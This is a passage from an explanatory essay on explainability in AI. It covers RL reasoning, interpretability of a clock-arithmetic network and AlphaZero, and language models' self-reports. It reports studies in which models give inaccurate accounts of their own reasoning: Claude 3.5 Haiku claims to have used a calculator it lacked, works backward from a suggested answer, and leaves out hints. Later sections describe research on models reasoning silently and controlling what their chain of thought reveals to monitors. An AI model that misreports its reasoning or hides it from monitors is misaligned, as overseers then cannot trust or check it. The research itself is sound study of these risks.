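The rewriting also changed how R1's reasoning sounds. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns, while R1 often writes "I", because DeepSeek thought users would find this more engaging. The company warns that this style may lead people to trust the model too much, and that it mostly reflects DeepSeek's design choices. R1's reasoning may sound like a person describing their thoughts because people edited the examples to sound that way.

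### Does reward create new reasoning?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using those it has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. If a base model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, it will usually fail when asked once. With 256 attempts, its chance of at least one success is

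1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92%

so the ability was there, even though one attempt would rarely reveal it.

With one attempt at each problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On one set of maths and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than the version trained with reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made the model more likely to follow good lines of reasoning it could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

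A base model might also reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning for some of the hardest AIME problems it had solved. For five of the six problems they could judge, the model had produced at least one valid solution. The result was much the same in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible.

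They found that one kind of training, copying a stronger model's reasoning, did extend what a model could solve. So worked solutions can still teach a model something its own attempts would not, if the person or model writing them includes the right things.

The tests covered particular models and training methods, so they don't rule out rewards producing new abilities, as they did in AlphaZero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) traces the limit to problems the model never solves, which matter most for extending its abilities. On these problems, as in the group of eight wrong attempts, training has no successful attempt to make more likely. The paper argues that a model can get past its base model's limits if training first gives it enough outside structure to start succeeding.

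Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the exact places where training with rewards makes a difference. They used a small base model that solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems in a single attempt, and a version trained with rewards that solved 19.3%. They let the base model write the solution, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, they used the trained model's choice.

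The combination solved 18.4%, achieving about 90% of the improvement, although the base model wrote 96% of the tokens. Part of the effect came from the first word. The trained model always began with "Alright", and making the base model start with that word, with no other help, raised its score to 13.2%.

This supports the view that the base model already had most of what it needed. But the phrase "a few decisions" in the paper's title is a little misleading. The combined solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's own, so 4% is about 250 choices in each solution, and every choice affects what the base model writes next.

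People also couldn't easily replace those choices with rules. Zhang and colleagues tried fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait", but these didn't produce the same benefit. It's easy to tell a student to check their work, but much harder to say exactly when. Training improved those choices without anyone having to state a rule.

The combination also beat the trained model, 67.5% to 61.4%, when both had 256 attempts at each problem. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that rewards reduce the variety of a model's solutions. Zhang and colleagues say the wider question is still open. Their main model had only 4 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest systems.

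### McCarthy's Advice Taker

People also give explanations to a language model after training, as instructions. The idea of directing a program by telling it things is almost as old as artificial intelligence. In 1958 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program called the Advice Taker in *Programs with Common Sense*. Changing a program's behavior normally meant rewriting it, but the Advice Taker would be "improvable merely by making statements to it", even by somebody who knew little or nothing about how it worked.

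His example was getting to the airport. The program would have facts such as "I am at my desk," "my desk and my car are at home," and "my home and the airport are in the same county." It would also have general rules, such as "you can walk between places at home" and "you can drive between places in the county." From these it would work out that I should walk to the car and drive to the airport. If you told it that the car had broken down, it should be able to look for another plan without being reprogrammed.

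The Advice Taker remained mostly a proposal. The statements had to be in formal logic, and somebody had to supply all the everyday knowledge the program would need to draw sensible conclusions from them. Cyc's staff later spent decades trying to write down such knowledge.

Language models do much of what McCarthy wanted, and they accept ordinary English. You can ask one to reply in French and leave out the prices without defining French or explaining what a price is. A description can even work better than examples. Guo and colleagues found that R1 consistently did worse when a request included worked examples, and they advise describing the problem and the desired form of answer instead.

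In the OpenAI talk, one of the researchers pointed out that people's requests often contain unstated assumptions. He said that spelling these out lets the model work on the problem instead of guessing what the person meant.

### How many instructions a model can follow

Another problem with spelling everything out is that a model may not follow every instruction in a long list. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, even the best model included only about 68% of them. Each instruction was easy on its own, so the difficulty came from the number of them. Newer models may well do better, but small error rates still compound, as they did with the 50 reasoning steps. A model that follows each of 50 independent instructions 98% of the time will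 follow all of them only about 36% of the time.

Many programmers write standing instructions for coding agents, which are language models that edit and test software by themselves. They keep the instructions in a file in each project, often called AGENTS.md, which might explain how to run the tests or which tools to use.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested these files in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026). Files written by the project's developers raised the agents' success rate by about 4% on average, while files written by language models lowered it by about 3%. The files also made the work over 20% more expensive. Part of the trouble was that the agents mostly followed the files, which led them to do testing and exploring that the task didn't need. The researchers recommend keeping the files to the minimum.

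Another 2026 study, by Lulla and colleagues, found that agents with such a file finished in about 29% less time and wrote about 17% less text. It covered 124 changes in ten projects and mainly measured efficiency, not whether the changes were correct. The two studies used different tasks, so both results could be right.

In Cho and colleagues' tutoring experiment, a model's description of what experts did was more useful than the experts' own description, but here the developers' files did better than the model's. This is probably because an agent can already read the code, so a summary of it adds little, whereas a developer may know things the code doesn't show. People's explanations are most useful when they supply something the model can't get from its training or find for itself.

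### Written values

Companies also write instructions for how a model should behave in general. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long document, which it calls a constitution, describing the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. The 2023 version was mostly a list of separate principles. The new one contains a few absolute rules, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties, but in most of it Anthropic explains its reasons and asks the model to use its judgement.

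Anthropic argues that a model that knows the reason for a rule can apply it more sensibly in situations nobody thought of. Dreyfus had similarly objected that rules weren't enough for expert systems. Anthropic also thinks rules aren't enough, but it expects a trained model to supply much of the judgement that Dreyfus thought a program would lack.

Claude reads the constitution as it would read a user's request, and Anthropic also uses the document during training, for example to produce training examples. The constitution can therefore influence the model's parameters, and its effect depends on how well training teaches the model to apply the written values to new cases.

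OpenAI had used a related method for o1, teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. In one example from the talk, someone asks for a historical essay on how people made poisons from household materials, with details of the preparation. In its chain of thought, the model reasons that history is a legitimate subject but that the rules forbid instructions for making dangerous chemicals, and then works out what the essay can include. On a set of difficult requests, including attempts to trick the model, 71% of GPT-4o's replies were safe, compared with 93% for o1-preview, an early version of o1. The two models differed in other ways, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement.

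### Is this programming by explanation?

One of OpenAI's examples for o1 comes close to what the argument about programming imagined. A person asks for a script, which is a short program, that takes a table written as

[1,2],[3,4],[5,6]

and swaps its rows and columns, which gives

[1,3,5],[2,4,6]

The model generates about 800 words of reasoning, by Understanding AI's count, and then writes the script. The person gets a working program by explaining something in English.

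But the explanation covers only the result. It leaves out how to split up the text, where to store the numbers and what order to print them in, which is most of what a programmer in 1958 would have had to write. An untrained network given the same sentence would produce gibberish. Training has given language models enough skill to fill many of the gaps that Polanyi thought a pupil must fill.

Instructing a language model is programming by explanation in the sense that people direct a computer by describing what they want. But this doesn't support the idea that programmers could have copied people's thinking if people had described it well enough. People can ask a model to fix an awkward sentence without knowing how they recognise one. The model learned how to do it in training, which stored that knowledge in its parameters, and the instruction determines when the model uses it.

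Instructing a language model is also less exact than ordinary programming, because the model may overlook an instruction or interpret it differently the next time. For a job such as payroll, a company can have the model write a program and run that instead. The rules are then explicit again and work the same way every payday, but someone still has to check how the program handles anything the request didn't mention, such as whether a paid holiday counts towards the forty hours.

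## Does it follow that learned systems cannot be explained?

The last step of the argument about programming is that nobody should expect a learned system to state its rules. Cheng defends a stronger claim, that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that nobody can explain. His proof goes roughly like this:

1. A full explanation of a language model would be a set of rules that people can read and that describes what the model does with every input.
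2. A set of readable rules is equivalent to an expert system.
3. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
4. So no set of readable rules covers everything a language model does.
5. So the abilities that language models have and expert systems lack are the ones that nobody can explain.

Step 3 is true of the expert systems people have built, but step 2 covers every possible set of readable rules, including rules no expert could have dictated. The learned soybean rules had the same if-then form as the pathologists' rules and produced better diagnoses. So the weakness of the rules specialists gave in interviews is poor evidence of how good readable rules can be.

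The proof also depends on what "readable" means. A printout of a language model's parameters and program would already be a complete set of rules. Cheng would presumably reply, fairly, that nobody can take in a trillion numbers. But then "readable" has to mean "short", and he needs evidence that no short set of rules exists.

Forty years of failing to find an explanation doesn't show that none exists. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, which describe what people do whether they know it or not. He knew of no circumstances in which scientists looking for such laws could say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws."

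Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4 either. If no set of rules covers everything a model does, then every explanation leaves something out, but what it leaves out may not matter much for the explanation's purpose.

Cheng also tries to rule out getting help from machines. He says that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a language model from explaining itself. The theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms of a certain kind leaves some statements about numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. It doesn't prevent a system from describing itself, and programmers have written many short programs that print their own full text. (Whether language models describe their own decisions accurately is a question for experiments.)

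People can check an explanation without understanding the person or system that produced it. That weakens Cheng's objection that if a larger system explained the model, somebody would have to explain the larger system. Biederman and Shiffrar worked out much of how Carlson sexed chicks by questioning him, even though he couldn't fully explain it himself. People and models might likewise succeed together, though Cheng doubts it because neither can fully explain itself.

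In practice, Cheng is less pessimistic than his proof. He thinks that partial explanations are valuable and can narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

Turing said that a learning machine's teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it, but might still be able to predict some of its behaviour. He was contrasting this with ordinary computing, in which a programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. His remark is about the person who trains the machine, and someone who studies it afterwards may find out more.

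### What a short explanation must get wrong

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a more careful result about description length. Suppose the shortest program that does everything a model does would fill 1,000 pages, and someone offers a ten-page explanation of the model. If the explanation gave the model's output for every input, it would itself be a shorter program that does the same thing, which contradicts the assumption. The explanation must therefore be wrong for at least one input.

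In symbols, let *K* be the length of the shortest program for something, *f* the model and *g* the explanation. If

*K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*

then *g*(*x*) differs from *f*(*x*) for some input *x*. The constant *c* allows for differences between programming languages.

This proof is sound, but the explanation might fail on only one input, such as a meaningless pattern of dots that nobody would show to a digit recogniser. Rao also points out that a short explanation can be perfect if the model's behaviour is simple, and that an explanation covering only some inputs can be much simpler than one covering them all. Nobody knows how long the shortest program for a leading language model would be. A large number of parameters doesn't mean the program must be long, since a huge network that did nothing but add two numbers correctly would behave exactly like a one-line program.

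Rao also claims that for a random table of yes-or-no answers, any explanation much simpler than the table must be wrong at least a quarter of the time, and he states this for explanations nearly as long as the table. That is too strong, because an explanation that copies 60% of the table and gives whichever answer is more common among the rest would be right at least 80% of the time. His proof works only for explanations less than about 18% as long as the table. A trained model is also unlikely to resemble a random table, because training on examples helps with new cases only if there is a pattern to learn.

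Rao also accepts any simple function as an explanation if its outputs nearly match the system's, even if it works in a completely different way. People usually want to know which steps actually produced the output. A faithful explanation has to name those steps, and researchers have to look inside the system to find them. This research is called interpretability.

### Adding on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small network does clock arithmetic. On an ordinary clock, five hours after 9 is 2. Their clock had 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network quickly memorised these sums but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it started getting nearly all of the others right.

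The researchers found that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles, a method nobody had given it. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which give the position of a point on a circle. It combines them using two formulas from school trigonometry:

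cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 270° and 150°, these give

0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

(−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

which are the cosine and sine of 60°.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer is at an angle of zero, so it scores 1, and every other answer scores less. But with 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are about 3° apart, so an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998.

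The network therefore uses five circles. On one of them, each number is 14 places further round than the one before, and on the others it is 35, 41, 42 or 52 places further round, so an answer that is wrong by one is a long way from the right place on every circle. If the five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network. When they removed the five circles from its calculations, it did no better than guessing. When they removed the other 95% of the circles it could have used, it did slightly better than before. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that, in a similar network, the random starting values determine which circles the network uses. People can therefore explain what the circles do even though nobody chose them.

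Nanda and colleagues said they had fully reverse-engineered the network, which was a slight exaggeration. They knew what went into its middle layer and what came out, but not how the layer turned one into the other. Nearly two years later, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this step for a related network in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. That network finds the point halfway between two numbers on the circle and then doubles its angle. For 40° and 80°, the halfway point is in the direction of 60°, and doubling that gives 120°, their sum. The middle layer does the doubling by adding up the areas of many thin rectangles under a curve, a standard way of approximating an integral. The researchers found the same method in another 150 networks.

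Multiplication shows how easily people can miss a rule. Earlier researchers had reported that networks trained to multiply on this kind of clock used every possible circle, with no simple pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found the pattern by reordering the numbers. On a clock with 113 numbers, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³. Their product is 3⁵, or 243, which is 17 on the clock. So you can multiply any two of these numbers by adding their exponents.

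When Nguyen arranged the numbers by their powers, four circles stood out, and 97% of the units in the middle layer each mostly followed one of them. No units did this when the numbers were in their usual order. The network had turned multiplication into addition and was adding angles again. About 80% of the networks trained from other random starting values used the same method.

These networks are much easier to explain than a language model. Researchers can test every possible sum, they already know the relevant mathematics, and any programmer could program the task in one line. The experiments show that training can produce rules that people can find and understand, but not that people can find the rules behind an ability nobody knows how to program.

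### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero is a harder case because it plays chess better than anyone who might try to explain it, but some of its knowledge resembles ours. Although it learned only by playing against itself, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could identify many human chess concepts from the numbers inside its network.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in AlphaZero for ideas that people don't already have. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it considers several ways the game could continue and picks the most promising one. They searched for patterns in the network's internal numbers that were either stronger or weaker throughout the chosen continuation than in the rejected ones. Such a pattern might represent the idea behind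 that continuation.

The researchers kept a pattern only if an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions with that pattern could learn to find them from examples. This removed 97.6% of the patterns. They then removed any they could describe just as well using human games as using AlphaZero's.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to learn three or four of the remaining ideas without being told what they were. For each idea, they first tried to solve four puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same idea.

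In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further along the diagonal, so that Black would advance a pawn to chase it away. It then moved the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king. White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better off, but the position would have been lost if the pawn had not advanced.

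All four grandmasters improved after the lesson. Three of them went from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the thirteen ideas, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

The experiment was small, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also mention that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. All four saw AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved with practice alone.

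The grandmasters learned the ideas from examples rather than from a verbal explanation, much as Polanyi thought a pupil learns what a teacher can't say. Schut and colleagues describe the idea in the bishop puzzle as using an opponent's weaknesses for longer-term goals, and they admit that this may not fully capture it. Few players could find the moves from that description. The experiment is some evidence that people can learn unfamiliar ideas from a machine by studying examples.

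### Models that people can read

It may be easier to train a readable system in the first place than to explain an unreadable one afterwards. In a 2019 article in Nature Machine Intelligence, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people often wrongly assume they must give up accuracy to do this. One of her examples is predicting whether somebody will be arrested again within two years. From records in Florida, a computer learned to predict an arrest for

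- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use. Four weights had also matched a neural network for most of the students who graded lecturers.

The comparison with COMPAS has limits. COMPAS is hard to understand partly because its owner keeps the formula secret, so the comparison doesn't test simple rules against the best neural network. Both methods are also right only about two-thirds of the time, and simple rules can more easily match complicated ones when nobody can predict the outcome well.

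Rudin's claim is mainly about tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of offences. A photograph has only pixels, so someone would first have to turn them into meaningful features, such as the nurse's "red".

Rules aren't always easy to understand, either. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that a very long list of rules can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Even a single weight can mislead. In a formula for flu risk, the weight for vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age, presumably because people at higher risk are more likely to get vaccinated.

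Being able to read a model can still prevent serious mistakes. Lipton describes one that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A doctor who saw this pattern would know not to use the model to decide who needs less treatment.

### Checking the result instead of the process

Sometimes people don't need to know how a system found an answer, because they can check the answer itself. An accountant doesn't have to understand a language model to test a payroll program it wrote.

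The same is true of a mathematical proof. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a proof, found by an internal Claude model, that settled the invariant subspace problem. If you stretch a rubber sheet sideways, a horizontal line through the middle gets longer but does not tilt or move up or down. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that every linear transformation of a complex space with finitely many dimensions keeps some line in place like this.

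For decades, mathematicians had wondered whether something similar was true in Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions. They wanted to know whether every well-behaved linear transformation keeps some smaller part of the space, other than the single point at zero, within itself. Claude showed that the answer is no by constructing one that doesn't.

The proof is also written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so a computer can check every step. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the proof passed three separate checking programs and confirms that the formal statement describes the original problem. The statement matters because a valid proof of a slightly different one wouldn't settle the problem, and mathematicians had already found counterexamples in a broader class of spaces. The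 mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step explanation for human readers.

This is a difficult case for Cheng. Finding such a proof is a valuable ability, and the proof is explicit knowledge that people can read and check. His claim could still be true of the process of finding it, because a proof doesn't show how the model came up with the idea.

Even an answer that a computer can check may be too long for people to understand. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

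Many other answers contain no steps to check. If a system labels a photograph of a wound "infected", a doctor can check the label by examining the patient, but that won't show whether the system based the label on the swelling or just on a pen mark on the skin. To find that out, someone has to study how the system produced it.

### How much researchers can explain in 2026

Researchers can explain only a small part of that process in the leading language models. Cheng quotes Anthropic's interpretability team, who compared this to understanding aviation "at the level of the Wright brothers" while already flying 747s.

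The leading language models are harder to explain than the clock network partly because they are much larger. The clock network has roughly 226,000 parameters, and they have over four million times as many. Yip and colleagues also say that finding simpler accounts of what middle layers do is an open problem, and they cite evidence that the simple features researchers usually look for don't capture all the structure in leading models. Researchers also can't test a language model on every possible input, which they can do with the clock network.

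Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of a whole model people understand. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced some of the steps that one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, took to answer short prompts. They said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only part of the calculation. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take several hours.

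## How accurate are language models' accounts of their own decisions?

The Anthropic researchers who traced steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku also tested whether the model could describe those steps. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

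Schools teach addition this way, but the researchers found that the model used a different method, with two calculations running side by side. One used the rough sizes of the numbers, something near 36 and something near 60, to estimate that the sum was near 92. The other used a memorised addition table for single digits to work out the last digit exactly. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

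Only 95 fits both results well, since it ends in 5 and is close to 92, while 85 is 7 away. Neither calculation involves carrying a 1.

The part of the model that handles "6 plus 9" also became active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In one case, the model had to fill in the year in a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal. For that journal, the year is the volume number plus 1959, so the answer was 1995. When the researchers swapped in the part for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses these parts to add.

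The model's explanation is a good account of why 36 + 59 is 95, but it doesn't describe what the model did. The researchers think the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but it learned to do sums through whatever changes to its parameters lowered the loss, so its explanations didn't have to match its method.

The researchers can't rule out other steps, but other models also seem to have their own ways of adding. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three of them represent numbers as points on a spiral and add by a version of the clock method. The spiral goes round like a clock face but also rises, so a number's position on it shows both its size and its angle.

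### Reporting the weights behind a choice

To measure how often models describe themselves wrongly, researchers need more than one addition problem. They need many decisions whose causes they can measure, like the choices between homes that Morris and colleagues used to test people. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) adapted this idea for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability*.

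They made up 100 shoppers, each choosing between options of one kind. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor chose between refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, and each shopper was given a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height was −80, he strongly preferred low ceilings.

The researchers trained the models further on 50 choices by each shopper, 5,000 in all. These examples showed the two options and the choice, but never the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices on behalf of each shopper, and the researchers calculated the weights it was using. These were close to the shoppers' random weights (correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini), so the models had learned the preferences.

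Next, the researchers asked each model to imagine being Macbeth comparing two flats and to report how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without saying which flat it would choose. They later trained the models to report the right weights for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlations between the reported weights and the weights the models used.

| Reported weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
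|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, before practice in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random preferences, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The models' existing preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The models' existing preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. So the models' reports were partly accurate before the practice and considerably more accurate after it.

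The last two rows come from 100 shoppers who had not appeared in the training, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. The models had to rely on what they already assumed such a person would like. Practice in reporting the random weights also made the models more accurate at reporting these preferences, which the researchers hadn't put there. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether this practice also improves reports about other processes, such as arithmetic.

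They compare the trained models with the best result for people, which they give as about 0.80. The comparison is only rough because the human figure averages separate correlations for each person, while the models' figures combine the weights of all the shoppers.

*Worth the Weight* describes two studies in which 436 people and several models chose between homes that differed on six attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. GPT-4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's reports matched theirs. But GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are more advanced, were at least as accurate as people.

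### Accurate reports that don't come from looking inward

Nisbett and Wilson warned that a plausible guess can be mistaken for self-knowledge. This is an even bigger problem with language models, because their training text contains so much about what people want in a home. A model whose preferences match most people's could correctly guess how much weight it gives each feature of a home without any knowledge of itself.

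Because the weights were random, common sense was no help in guessing them. Macbeth was as likely to want a small flat with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings. To make sure, Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned the shoppers' preferences. These models played the same role as Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders, but their answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights that the trained models were using.

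A model could also read its earlier choices and infer the weights from them, as an observer would. Plunkett and colleagues prevented this by asking for each report in a new conversation that contained no choices.

Even with these controls, common sense may account for some of the models' accuracy in *Worth the Weight*, because they chose homes by their own preferences. It may also account for some of the accuracy with Jean Valjean and the other new shoppers. Common sense explains less well why practice with random weights improved those reports, unless the practice mainly taught the models how to answer this kind of question.

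Even the reports of random weights may not be introspection. Someone who had watched Macbeth choose 50 flats could report that he likes low ceilings without introspecting. The models may have learned facts like this during training, then used them both to choose and to report. Plunkett and colleagues say that they didn't test whether the models were introspecting, and that learning the preferences may simply have made the models disposed to report them correctly.

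An earlier experiment by Felix Binder and others comes closer to testing for special access. After some training, each model could predict its own answers better than another model could. But a model can do this by working out the answer and then describing it, much as you can find out whether you'd accept a second slice of cake by imagining the offer. That is a kind of self-knowledge, but it doesn't explain why the model gives that answer.

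When nobody can check a model's reports about its decisions, it matters where those reports come from, even if they are accurate. A report based on common sense will be right only when the model's reasons are ordinary, and people most need to hear about the strange ones.

### Does the chain of thought mention the hint?

Writing a chain of thought is more like thinking aloud than explaining a decision afterwards, but the text could still be misleading. Anthropic asks whether it gives the steps the model actually took, or is sometimes a plausible argument for an answer the model had already reached.

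Its researchers found examples of both in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote out its steps, and the researchers saw it compute the square root of 64 internally. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model couldn't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation.

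They then told the model that someone had worked out the cosine problem by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Internally, it had worked backwards from the suggested answer, since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. (For an angle in radians, the cosine is actually about 0.755.) When the researchers suggested different answers, the written steps led to those instead. On the square root problem, the model reached the right answer whatever they suggested.

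Researchers can run a simpler version of this test on many questions without looking inside the model. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert prefers option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Plunkett and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and others, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, whose title summarizes the result.

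Arav Dhoot repeated an earlier experiment by Emmons and others on eleven models to see whether the kind of hint matters. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but when they had to do a calculation to use the hint, they wrote it in the chain of thought. A model can use the hint "the answer is C" without writing anything down, but if the hint is a long sum whose result is the number of the right option, the model may have to write out the sum.

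As with people thinking aloud, the parts of a chain of thought that a model needs for its next step are the most likely to be faithful, so chains of thought are useful even though they leave things out. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that the leading models' chains of thought were generally but not perfectly revealing, and that longer ones usually revealed more. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading them can catch misbehaviour far better than looking only at a model's actions and final answers.

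Training can increase or decrease how much language models reveal about their decisions. Some researchers had reported that chains of thought become more faithful early in reinforcement learning, although the training did not aim for this. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that this effect depends strongly on the training data, and that varied data is important.

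### Solving problems without writing anything

If models mostly write down what they can't do silently, their chains of thought will reveal less as they learn to do more silently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has been measuring how much models can do silently by having them solve maths problems without writing any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

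*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a separate test on 37 sets of tasks, including maths, puzzles and programming. It estimates how long people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. This was probably between 15 and 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

The estimate for Astra is rough because the tasks were too easy for it. It got at least 98% right on ten of the sets, so the researchers added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed it would fail them all. This lowered one version of the estimate from two and a half hours to 19 minutes.

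Without writing out their working, GPT-5.5 solved 39% of a set of competition maths problems and Astra solved 77%. But Astra solved only 31% of the sudokus and 24% of the crosswords, so silent reasoning still has clear limits.

The researchers also tried adding meaningless text to the questions. When they put the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points. The model apparently used the extra tokens to do more of the calculation before it had to answer. Because the numbers were unrelated to the problem, reading them would not show anyone how the model solved it.

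OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces silent reasoning partly to the first stage of training. Base models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without writing out the steps, and some changes to the network's design improve this ability too. The trend is hard to avoid because developers want better base models for many other reasons.

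The same study found that reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models, can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. AISI tested this control by telling models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to leave things out, the test doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary use.

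Developers commonly have one model check another by reading its reasoning as well as its actions (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

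A model that solves a problem without writing out its reasoning can still write an explanation afterwards. But that explanation may describe a correct method that the model didn't use, as Claude's did when it described carrying the 1. A newer model's chain of thought might also not mention a hint that an older model had to work through in writing, even if the newer model isn't hiding anything. Practice has a similar effect on people's reports of their own thinking.

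### Failures people share and failures they don't

People share many of these failures. When models follow a simple hint without mentioning it, they are like the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings. Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't mention looking up 6 plus 9, and people can't say how they recall their times tables either. Both people and models describe their decisions more accurately when given a list of attributes and asked how much each one counted.

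Most people who say they carry the 1 when adding have done it many times on paper, so even if they now add another way, the explanation describes something they once did. But a language model can learn the same explanation from other people's text without ever having used the method internally. It can also learn explanations that could never be true of it, such as that it used a calculator.

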